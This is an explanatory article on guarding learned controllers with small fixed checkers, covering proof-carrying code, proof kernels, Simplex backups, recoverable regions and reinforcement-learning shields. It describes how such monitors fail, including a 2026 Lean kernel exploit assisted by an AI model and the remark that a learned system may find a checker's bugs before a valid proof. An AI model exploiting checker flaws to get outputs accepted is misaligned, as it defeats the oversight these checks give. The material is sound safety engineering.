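# Verifying Learned Controllers with Separate, Fixed Checkers

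## Learned controllers, checkers and the trusted base

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that chooses a machine's next action from its sensor readings, using a rule learned from training data. No engineer wrote this rule, and nobody can work it out by reading the thousands or billions of numbers that encode it. One response is to leave the controller as it is and add a checker, a short, handwritten program that accepts or rejects the controller's output. The checker stays the same when the controller is retrained. Computer scientists have long used separate checkers for mathematical proofs and untrusted code, and the same approach is now used in robots, vehicles and software agents built on language models.

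### Policies, environments and traces

A policy is a function from observations to actions. A learned policy is one produced by training, and engineers call a policy that drives a physical system a controller. The environment is whatever the actions affect and the observations describe, such as a road, a warehouse floor or a file system. A trace is the sequence of states and actions in a run, from start to finish.

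Language-model agents fit this scheme less neatly than cruise control. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. A Kubernetes operator, which keeps a cluster of servers in a prescribed configuration, executes a mapping that its developer fixed beforehand. An agent built on a language model composes its course of action while it runs, from a goal, its observations, its memory and the available tools. Foster concedes that the underlying model is still a fixed function at that stage, taking in text and returning the next tool call. It therefore counts as a learned policy here, though one with an enormous range of possible inputs. The agent also stays within its action vocabulary, interfaces and permissions, which are limits that a checker can use.

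A physical case is easier to calculate with. Consider a cart 16 m from a wall and rolling towards it at 10 m/s. Every 0.5 s a learned policy reads the distance and the speed and picks an acceleration, negative for braking. The brakes give at most b = 5 m/s², so at full braking the cart needs v/b = 10/5 = 2 s to stop. Its speed falls evenly from v to zero, which makes the average speed v/2, and over those 2 s it covers

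(v/2) × (v/b) = v²/(2b) = 100/10 = 10 m.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) uses the same formula for a car that follows another car. The starting condition is that the gap exceeds v²/(2B), where v is the relative speed and B is the braking constant. A neural network replaces the classical rule "brake at B".

### What testing leaves open

Suppose engineers start the cart from 10,000 randomly drawn states and it never hits the wall. They can then conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03% for starting states drawn in the same way. This is useful evidence, but it does not rule out some combination of distance and speed at which the network accelerates. Testing every combination is infeasible even in this simple example, because two 32-bit readings have 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take more than half a million years to test at a million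 per second.

With an ordinary formula such as v²/(2b), an engineer can fill in the gaps between samples, because the result changes in a known way from one input to the next. Neural networks come with no such assurance. Komendantskaya recounts the discovery by Szegedy and colleagues that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can flip the classification of even a very accurate network. The property that fails in such cases, robustness, has an exact definition. A network f is robust around an input x̂ if, for every x,

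‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where ε and δ are small constants. The difficulty sits in "for every x", which takes in inputs that no data set contains, and on that ground Komendantskaya argues that networks cannot learn robustness from data alone. The requirement on the braking network has the same shape: for every pair of readings with a gap above v²/(2B), it must brake at B or harder. A million correct samples leave that unproved.

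Specialised solvers can prove statements of this kind about some networks. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) see severe problems with scaling such proofs to large foundation models and with specifying what to prove. They also think tests of model accuracy, input diversity or neural coverage give limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. They propose instead to run the learned controller under a runtime monitor and to check a model's outputs independently wherever someone can specify correctness formally. The need for a formal specification is a demanding requirement, and it limits every method of this family.

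### A small, fixed checker

The policy may have billions of parameters, come from an outside supplier and change next month. If a checker tests every action before it takes effect, and the checker is right, none of this weakens the guarantee. The guarantee then depends on a much shorter list of things, the trusted base. Six terms recur in descriptions of such arrangements:

| Term | Meaning | Example with the cart |
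|---|---|---|
| Trusted base | Everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, including the checker, its rule and its inputs | The checking program, the figure of 5 m/s² for the brakes, the distance sensor |
| Soundness | A sound checker never accepts what breaks the rule | It never passes a command after which the cart can no longer stop short of the wall |
| False block | The rejection of an action that complies with the rule | It refuses a gentle acceleration with the wall 200 m away |
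| Invariant | A condition that holds in every state the system can reach | The distance to the wall always exceeds v²/(2b) |
| Type-like invariant | A fixed condition on the form or fields of an action or state, which a checker can decide without knowing how the policy reasons | The commanded acceleration is a number no lower than −5 m/s² |
| Safety property | A rule whose every violation shows up in some finite beginning of a trace | The cart never touches the wall |

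Soundness alone is cheap, since a checker that rejects everything has it. The engineering lies in staying sound while keeping false blocks rare.

Type-like invariants are the easiest conditions to check and often the least informative. A command of zero acceleration is a well-formed number within range, so a policy that always issues it passes every such check, yet the cart hits the wall after 1.6 s. The invariant in the table is more informative because it turns a rule about the future (no collision, ever) into a condition on the present distance and speed. Some rules are not safety properties. Liveness properties require that something eventually happen, and checking hyperproperties may require comparing two or more runs.

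### Why checking can be easier than producing

Small checkers rely on the fact that confirming a result can be much easier than finding it. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from their product may be infeasible. The producer of a result has to search for it and can use any method, including guesswork and neural networks. The checker only has to confirm the result, and can often do so quickly if the producer also supplies a certificate, which is a finite object, such as a proof, that makes the claim easier to confirm than to find.

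Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, describe a system that relies on this gap. It lets an operating-system kernel, the core program that manages a computer's memory and devices, run machine code from an untrusted application inside the kernel's own memory. In this scheme, called proof-carrying code, the kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, and the application's author must send the code with a formal proof that the code follows it. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the code at full speed.

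In one of their examples, a kernel keeps a table in which each entry has two words, a tag and a data word. An application may read both words of its own entry, but may write the data word only if the tag is nonzero. The kernel passes the address of the tag in register r0, and the data word is 8 bytes further on. An application submits seven instructions that add one to its data word. The kernel works backwards through them. For each load it adds the condition that the address be readable, for each store it adds the condition that the address be writable, and at each branch it records the condition for taking each path. The result is that r0 and r0 + 8 must be readable and, if the tag is nonzero, r0 + 8 must be writable. The proof must derive this statement from the kernel's guarantees about r0, and every step must be an instance of a published rule. The code computes the tag's address as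 r0 + 8 − 8, so one step proves that this equals r0 in 64-bit arithmetic. The checker confirmed the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

The kernel computes the statement to be proved from the code it received, so an attacker cannot get unsafe code accepted by tampering. Altered code normally yields a different statement, which the old proof does not prove. In the rare case where the proof still holds for the altered code, that code is also safe.

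Necula and Lee also certified four packet filters, small routines that decide which network packets an application receives. Their prover took 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof when it needed no human help. The checker, about five pages of C code, validated a proof in 1 to 3 milliseconds, at least a thousand times faster.

Besides those five pages, the trusted base includes the procedure that turns code into a statement, the proof rules, and the description of the processor. That description leaves out the pipeline, the cache, timing and interrupts. Necula and Lee omitted these on purpose, because a complete description would be extremely complex and probably hard to trust. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula admits that he chose the rules of arithmetic "a bit haphazardly" and extended the logic as the need arose, and each addition also has to be true. The central premise, that checking proofs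 is much easier than generating them, is not a theorem, and Necula calls it an intuition. The best support for it comes from loops, where a proof needs a condition that every pass through the loop preserves. Finding one is very hard in general, and the producer does that work offline.

Proof assistants, in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check, use the same division. In Lean, a large component called the elaborator turns what the user writes into an explicit formal proof, and another component, called the kernel, checks every step against the rules of the logic. Mario Carneiro, in a thread in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), described the kernel as a backup in case of errors in the elaborator, which is "much bigger and more likely to have bugs". The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a student, a search program or a language model.

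A small kernel can still be wrong. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a second checker for Lean, written in Lean, which can verify all of mathlib, Lean's large mathematical library, and runs 20–50% slower than the original. Work on proving parts of the kernel correct uncovered a soundness bug, since fixed. A worse one surfaced in 2026, when Ramana Kumar presented a formal refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The proof was wrong, but both Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* attributes Lean's failure to incomplete handling of one kind of data definition, which let a proof bypass the type checker. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, a missing check on a type name. According to the forum summary *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, Kumar's proof used an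 expression that older versions of Nanoda accepted and put it where Lean's kernel never inspected it.

The second checker was still worth having, since the exploit needed a separate bug in each program and a fix for Nanoda already existed. But an AI model helped with the work, and Kumar could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the Nanoda bug. A capable learned system that searches for whatever a fixed checker accepts may find the checker's bugs before it finds a valid proof.

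Java offers a case with a humbler goal. Java programs travel as bytecode, instructions for a virtual machine that runs on many kinds of hardware. The machine has no guarantee that a trustworthy compiler produced a given file, as Oracle's *Chapter 4. The class File Format* points out, and so it must verify each file itself. Leroy, in *Java bytecode verification*, lists five conditions for proper operation:

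- every instruction receives arguments of the types it expects;
- the stack of intermediate values never overflows or runs empty;
- execution stays within the method's own code and lands only on valid instructions;
- a program stores something in a register before loading from it;
- a program initialises each object before using it.

The verifier establishes these by running the program on types instead of values. Integer addition, for instance, requires two entries marked "int" on top of the stack and replaces them with one "int". Where two paths meet, one carrying an object of class D and the other an object of class E, the verifier assumes only that the object belongs to their closest common parent class. If the simulation cannot continue, the verifier rejects the code.

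Newer class files include a certificate that lists the types that hold at the start of each block of code, so the verifier does not have to infer them. This helps less than certificates do in proof-carrying code. Leroy reports that inference usually examines each instruction at most twice, and that the certificates in an early scheme for small devices were about half the size of the code.

Smart cards have only 1 or 2 kilobytes of working memory. To fit on them, one verifier requires each register to keep a single type throughout a method and the stack to be empty at every branch. These restrictions also cause false blocks, because the verifier rejects some legal programs. Its designers kept the checker strict and had the code's producer use a tool to rewrite each program before loading, which adds less than 2% to code size.

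Even with a flawless bytecode verifier, array bounds, null references and access rights still need checks at run time. Leroy notes that most known attacks by applets, the small programs that web pages once loaded, exploited bugs in Java's libraries without breaking type safety, so the verifier's rule did not cover them. A neural network compiled to bytecode would also pass the verifier, because its code is mostly additions and multiplications on numbers of the right type. No rule about single instructions can establish whether the network's output brakes the cart in time.

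### Before deployment or before each action

Proof-carrying code and the bytecode verifier check a program once, before it runs. Java checks array bounds during execution, each time the program accesses an array. Packet filters give an idea of how much run-time checking slows a program. The Berkeley Packet Filter interprets each filter and tests its memory references as it runs, and the certified filters of Necula and Lee were about ten times faster. For the filter with the most complex address calculation of the four they tested, the time saved exceeded the time spent checking the proof after about 1,200 packets, little more than a second of traffic on the network they measured.

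For a learned policy, it is often better to check each action before it is taken than to check the whole policy before deployment. A check before deployment must cover every input, which is hard when the network is large and opaque, and engineers must repeat it after retraining. A check before each action covers only one measured state and one proposed command. It needs no access to the network's internals and works unchanged after the network is retrained. However, it must finish in time, for example within the cart's 0.5 s cycle, and it relies on the sensors at every step. The designer must also decide beforehand what happens after a rejection, because the cart is still rolling towards the wall when the checker rejects a command.

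## Switching to a backup controller

When the checker rejects a command, something else has to control the machine. For the cart, this can be a second controller with a single rule, to brake at 5 m/s² until the cart stands still. Engineers can analyse such a backup completely. An untrusted controller, a trusted backup and a switch between them make up the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) presents it as a general technique for combining two algorithms, in which one contributes safety and the other contributes features. Each control cycle has four steps:

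1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. A decision module, which is the checker in this design, predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. The decision module tests whether the backup could still keep the system safe from that state onwards.
4. If it could, the action takes effect. Otherwise the backup takes over.

The trusted base contains the decision module, the backup, the model used for the prediction and the sensors, but not the network. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, because the network's commands reach the machine only while the monitored conditions hold. The backup can be slow and clumsy because it only has to keep the machine safe. A second neural network would be a poor backup because it might fail on the same input as the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that learned components often share design faults.

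### The recoverable set

Everything depends on the test in step 3. Write f(s, a) for the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s, and β(s) for the backup's action in s. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable region as the largest set R of states such that

- R contains no unsafe state, and
- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R as well.

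An action a is recoverable in state s if f(s, a) lies in R. For the cart, R is the set of states where the distance d to the wall is at least v²/(2b).

R is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brake can stop it in time.

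Even a test of whether the present state lies in R can detect danger too late. When the cart is 16 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, it needs 10 m to stop. Its state is therefore recoverable, and a decision module that checked only the present state would let any command through. Suppose the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². Half a second later the cart is 10.75 m from the wall, moving at 11 m/s, and needs 12.1 m to stop. The module's next test detects this and the backup brakes at full force, but the cart still hits the wall at 3.7 m/s.

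The decision module must therefore test the state after the proposed action. With a cycle of T = 0.5 s, it accepts an acceleration a if

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d.

Here vT + aT²/2 is the distance that the cart covers during the cycle, and (v + aT)²/(2b) is the distance that it needs to stop from its new speed. At 16 m and 10 m/s the test gives these results:

| Proposed acceleration (m/s²) | Covered in the cycle (m) | Needed to stop afterwards (m) | Total (m) | Result |
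|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 4.38 | 5.63 | 10.00 | accepted |
| 0 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 15.00 | accepted |
| 0.87 | 5.11 | 10.89 | 16.00 | accepted, at the limit |
| 2 | 5.25 | 12.10 | 17.35 | rejected |

The limit is the value of a at which the total equals the distance. With these numbers, the total is 15 + 1.125a + 0.025a², which reaches 16 at a ≈ 0.87.

Safety follows by induction. If the decision module accepts an action, the test guarantees that the next state is in R. If it rejects the action, the backup takes over and, by the definition of R, keeps the state in R. Suppose the network always commands zero acceleration. The decision module accepts the first command. In the next cycle the cart is 11 m from the wall, but holding its speed for another cycle and then braking would take 15 m. The module therefore rejects the command, and the backup brakes, stopping the cart 1 m from the wall.

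The induction holds only if the system starts inside R. If someone switches the system on when the cart is 9 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, every command fails the test and the backup cannot prevent the collision.

R also depends on the backup. If the designers choose a gentler backup that brakes at 3 m/s², the cart needs 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s. The starting state then lies outside R, although the brakes could stop the cart in 10 m. In more complex systems, the designers rarely know R exactly and must use a smaller region that they can prove safe, which causes more false blocks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this with several backups for a mobile robot. While the robot runs, their system constructs a safe region for the current context and switches between backups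 to enlarge that region. The system stayed safe both when they injected faults and when it used a main controller trained to imitate recorded behaviour.

Designers can also avoid writing R as a formula by having the decision module simulate the backup from the predicted state and check that it reaches a state where the system can safely remain indefinitely. For example, a car can park, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so their backups usually fly a holding circle. Hobbs and colleagues point out that these simulations compute only a finite number of points, so they can miss a violation between two points, and that their predictions become less accurate further into the future.

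### Backups that nobody has verified

Proving that the backup is safe is often the hardest part of a Simplex design. When the dynamics and constraints are linear, engineers can compute a suitable backup and decision module directly, but no comparable method exists for nonlinear systems. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) drop the proof and have the decision module check the backup's plans at run time.

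In their design, the backup produces a whole sequence of commands, starting with the one the network just proposed. For the cart, this could be one cycle at zero acceleration followed by four cycles of full braking. The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the system stays safe while it carries out the commands and then repeats the last one forever. An accepted sequence replaces the stored one. The machine then carries out the first stored command and keeps the rest as a plan for the next cycle. If the next proposal is unsafe or the check does not finish in time, the cart continues with the stored braking commands.

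Mehmood and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe whatever the two controllers produce, as long as the first stored sequence is permanently safe and the decision module accepts only permanently safe ones. As with soundness, a decision module that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem, so they prove a second one, called transparency. Under this theorem, the main controller's commands always take effect if they are all recoverable and if the backup finds, and the decision module accepts, a safe continuation whenever one exists.

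They tested the design in simulations of F-16 aircraft that start evenly spaced on a circle. The main controller steers each one straight to the opposite side, which would make them all collide at the centre. The backup uses neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks handle one intruder at a time, so each aircraft runs them against every other aircraft and follows the turn advice for the closest one. The decision module enforced 1,500 feet of horizontal separation, while near mid-air collision rules require 500.

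| Aircraft | Smallest separation with the networks alone | Smallest separation with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe, but they turned the aircraft much further off course than necessary. Black-Box Simplex intervened only as much as the 1,500-foot rule required.

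In another simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle at the same time. The decision module rejected ten proposals, and the robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required 1.7. For seven robots, a check that allowed for sensor errors or disturbances took about 2 milliseconds.

The aircraft are harder to check in time. Mehmood and colleagues report that a laptop simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and their system makes a decision every 2 seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight between decisions, while crossing the circle takes nearly 2 minutes. If a check finishes late, the aircraft stay safe but return to the stored plan, which at the start is to fly in circles. The theorem also assumes that the simulation matches the real dynamics.

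### Returning control to the network

In the original Simplex design, the backup keeps control until an operator re-enables the main controller. This is safe, but the machine may never finish its task. Handing control back as soon as the test passes can make the machine start and stop repeatedly. Suppose the cart stands 1 m from the wall and the network always commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². The decision module accepts the command for two cycles, then the backup brakes the cart to a stop, and the network's command passes again. The cart lurches forward three times before it comes to rest 10 cm from the wall.

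Engineers call rapid switching between the learned controller and its backup chatter. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out actuators and make a ride unpleasant. Hysteresis reduces chatter by setting a stricter condition for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away. Designers can also latch the backup, so that it stays in control until it has completed a manoeuvre or a person releases it. Filters based on barrier functions avoid the abrupt switch by changing the proposed command only as much as safety requires.

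Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex returns control to the network automatically and also retrains it. In one version, the decision module simulates the network in control for a number of steps and returns control only if no new switch to the backup would occur. In a simpler version, it waits until the system is far enough from the switching boundary. The choice between versions does not affect safety, because every later action still has to pass the test.

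Their main example is a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 obstacles, with distance sensors pointing in 32 directions. The rover must stay 0.2 m from every obstacle and needs another 0.2 m to stop from its top speed of 0.8 m/s. A further 0.01 m allows for parts of obstacles that lie between two sensor beams. When the rover is at top speed, the decision module therefore switches to the backup controller if the next step would bring the closest reading below 0.41 m. It returns control once that reading reaches 0.81 m.

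While the backup drives, a training program simulates one step of what the network would have done, assigns a large penalty if the action is unrecoverable, and updates the network. Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points. The backup took over in 456 of these runs, which produced about 71,000 updates. They then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, down from 100 before the updates, and reached the target in 970, up from 865. Three million further steps of ordinary training improved the network less. The obstacles never moved, so these results give little evidence of how the network would perform in new surroundings. The rover also still needs its decision module because of the eight remaining failures.

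In the other main example, the network controls an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin lowers blood sugar to a dangerous level, and the device cannot remove insulin once delivered, so the only backup is to switch off the pump. The decision module must therefore reject a dose if blood sugar would fall too low even with the pump off after delivery. Phan and colleagues stopped the network's training early so that it would make mistakes. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When tested without the backup, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, while the retrained network never did. A well-trained network would not improve as much, because the original network was so poor.

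Phan and colleagues also found that the way a checker is used in training affects how often a network proposes unrecoverable actions. They trained networks to balance a pendulum. In one group, the backup's action replaced each unrecoverable action, and the network learned only from the replacement, so training did not discourage the original proposal. These networks proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Other networks received a penalty for the unrecoverable action itself and proposed none.

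### Ground-collision avoidance in aircraft

The untrusted controller in Simplex can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which had been on these jets since 2014, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

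Auto GCAS has one backup manoeuvre on the F-16, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if this manoeuvre began now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When the path meets the terrain plus a safety buffer, the system starts the manoeuvre and ends it as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Preventing collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so. In a 1995 study to find out when an intervention counts as unnecessary, pilots flew towards the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded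 that pilots accept an automatic recovery if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could succeed.

This ranking leaves deliberate gaps in the protection. Auto GCAS does not start the manoeuvre during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is flying too slowly, or if a subsystem it relies on has failed. A pilot can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. Any claim about the system's safety has to exclude these situations.

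Certification gives aircraft makers a further reason to use Simplex. In commercial aviation, they must provide evidence about every failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. By the statistics used for the cart's 10,000 test runs, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show such a rate by testing alone. With Simplex, they can concentrate the verification on the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. The standards organisation ASTM's standard F3269 covers this approach for unmanned aircraft. Its original version builds on Simplex, and a later one also allows for filters that modify commands. Hobbs and colleagues regard runtime assurance as a near-term path to certification, but think engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

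F3269 allows an aircraft to have several backups, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. These backups can conflict, as when pulling up to avoid the ground would carry the aircraft into a no-fly zone. One experimental design keeps the backups separate and handles the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so it can break the less critical rule. A single integrated backup could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both rules, but it takes longer to develop and costs considerably more.

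More recent flight tests replaced the switch with a gradual transition. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports September 2024 flights of the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for autonomy research. The aircraft's software used barrier functions to blend the pilot's inputs smoothly with those of a backup controller. The software passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to breach the safety limits. A human supplied the untrusted commands here too, so the flights do not show how often the software would have to override a neural network.

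### Neural networks on real hardware

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used neural networks to control a pendulum and a rover in their laboratory. A network can fail because its command is wrong or late, or because an attacker has taken over its computer. They therefore ran the network in one virtual machine and the backup controller and safety monitor in another, on the same chip. A small program called a hypervisor kept the two virtual machines apart.

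The pendulum stands upright on a rotating arm and falls over without constant correction. The monitor computes a number from the angles and speeds that is 0 in perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can certainly recover. The backup takes over when the number exceeds 1 and returns control to the network only when it falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup brought it back.

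The monitor tests the pendulum's present state, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next one. They left the prediction out because a complete cycle, including the network's response, took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. They also argue that their estimate of the recoverable region lies well inside the true region, and no command in their experiments moved the pendulum from inside the estimated region to a state from which it could not recover. This evidence covers only one pendulum, and the induction used to show that the cart stays safe does not apply to the pendulum.

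In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a network chooses a command and how long to hold it, since longer intervals save communication. The checker predicts a critical quantity, such as an angle, at the end of the interval. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the backup takes over and the interval drops to its minimum. The backup pushes harder as the angle grows, up to the motor's limit. The threshold is below the angle at which the backup would reach that limit, so it still has force in reserve when it takes over. The proof covers a linear approximation of the dynamics.

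Nesti and colleagues' rover drives along a corridor about 2 m wide, and its backup controller limits the speed near obstacles. The limit is 1.5 m/s in the outermost of three zones and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the innermost zone, the rover stops until a person releases it. They set the zone boundaries by experiment because the wheels slip on the floor. When they drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command followed within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the backup limited the speed several times, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

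They made the zones at the sides smaller than those in front, since larger ones would have repeatedly stopped the rover in such a narrow space. They justify this by the network's normal speed limit of 1 m/s, but their simulated attack removed that limit. The side zones therefore rely partly on the network, which the architecture treats as untrustworthy. The pendulum's stability region has little in common with the rover's measured braking distances, and Nesti and colleagues note that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system.

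## Shields computed from a temporal-logic rule

Engineers worked out separate switching rules for the pendulum and the rover by hand. A shield is a runtime checker that an algorithm computes. Its designer supplies a formal rule and a finite model of the environment, and the algorithm works out which actions are safe in each state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards, so it normally learns that an action is harmful by taking it. A shield blocks harmful actions from the start of training, when the policy still chooses almost at random.

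### From a rule to a game

Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and it flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A policy trained to save heating energy operates the valve.

Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on", and X means "at the next step". With one step per second, the rule has four parts:

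- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- the same formula with "open" and "close" exchanged

The third line applies when the valve closes. If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

An algorithm translates the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. The automaton reads a trace step by step and enters an error state as soon as the trace breaks the rule. The level limits need only one ordinary state besides the error state. The valve rule needs more, because the automaton must track how long ago the valve changed. A shield can therefore enforce rules about sequences of actions as well as conditions on single states.

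The model of the environment is another automaton. It lists how the water level can change under each valve setting and leaves out the heater and the energy use. It can be coarse, as long as it includes every change in water level that can happen in the real tank.

The algorithm pairs the states of the two automata and treats the pairs as positions in a game. In each round, the controller picks an action, and an imaginary opponent, called the environment, picks one of the outcomes that the model allows. The controller loses if the rule automaton ever reaches its error state. A controller that wins against the worst possible choices is safe for any behavior of the water that the model allows.

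To solve the game, the algorithm starts with all positions that do not break the rule and repeatedly deletes those with no safe action:

W₀ = all safe states

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ that have at least one action whose every outcome lies in Wₖ

The computation stops when a pass deletes no states. The surviving states form the winning region, where the controller always has an action that keeps the system in the region. The environment can force a violation from any deleted state, whatever the controller does. The shield therefore permits exactly those actions that cannot lead out of the winning region.

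A smaller tank, whose level is always a whole number, illustrates the full procedure. Opening the valve raises the level by 1 or 2, closing it lowers the level by 1 or 2, and the environment chooses the amount. Suppose levels 1 to 4 are safe.

| Level | Opening leads to | Closing leads to | The shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 or −1 | opening only |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 0 | opening only |
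| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 1 | closing only |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 3 or 2 | closing only |

Every level has a safe action, so the algorithm deletes nothing. But the shield allows the policy only one action at each level. If level 5 is also safe, the policy can choose freely at level 3.

Now suppose only levels 1 to 3 are safe. At level 2, opening might lead to 4 and closing might lead to 0, so the first pass deletes level 2. Levels 1 and 3 remain, because opening at 1 leads to 2 or 3 and closing at 3 leads to 2 or 1. With level 2 gone, both of these actions can lead to a deleted state, so the second pass deletes levels 1 and 3. The winning region is empty, so no shield exists. The designers learn this before training anything, and the result applies to every controller, learned or not.

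In a Simplex design, the recoverable region depends on the chosen backup. The winning region accounts for every possible controller, so under the model it is the largest region in which any controller could guarantee the rule.

The game for the 100-litre tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100 and break the rule.

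Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. For every blocked action, some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far could cause a violation after that action, whatever the controller did next. The real environment may be more benign, so a coarse model causes false blocks. A model that is too narrow is worse, because the game counts as won as soon as the environment does something the model excludes. The shield therefore guarantees nothing if the inflow reaches 3 litres per second.

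### Filtering the menu or replacing the choice

A preemptive shield removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses from the rest. The learning algorithm must handle a set of available actions that changes from state to state.

A post-posed shield lets the policy choose any action and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. This works with any learning algorithm, and even with a finished policy that can't be retrained. The designer has to decide what the replacement should be. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, list three options: a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action to which the policy assigns the highest value. A poor replacement reduces performance. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a post-posed shield can force safe but inferior behaviour in dangerous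 situations.

Replacing an action also complicates learning, because the reward that follows belongs to an action the policy did not choose. The training program can penalise the rejected action, or it can credit that action with the reward its replacement earned. If it gives the credit, the policy may rate unsafe actions as highly as safe ones and still propose them after training. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a penalty may not remove these proposals either, and conclude that the shield must stay in place after training in both cases.

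The policy can also rank several actions instead of submitting just one. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action, and the policy can learn from all the rejected ones in the same step.

### Learning speed in the first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded training on five tasks. Four of them had these rules and computing times:

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield |
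|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid with four bombs | Hit no wall, and stay on a bomb for at most two steps in a row | 2 s |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Hit neither the walls nor the opponent | 0.6 s |
| Simulated car driving around a block | Hit no wall | 2 s |
| Hot-water tank | The four-part rule above | under 1 s |

In both grids, only unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded robots tended to learn faster. Robots that ranked three actions could learn from up to four actions in one step. In the larger grid, the only robot to find the best path was one of these, and it received no penalties for blocked actions. In the smaller grid, an unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward, so penalties alone did not work as well as the shield.

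The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing when training ended. In the water tank task, all policies found the best way to run the valve, but the shielded ones needed much less time. The fifth task was the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out and must not surface early without any rescued divers. The shield prevented all violations of these rules and did not change the learning speed.

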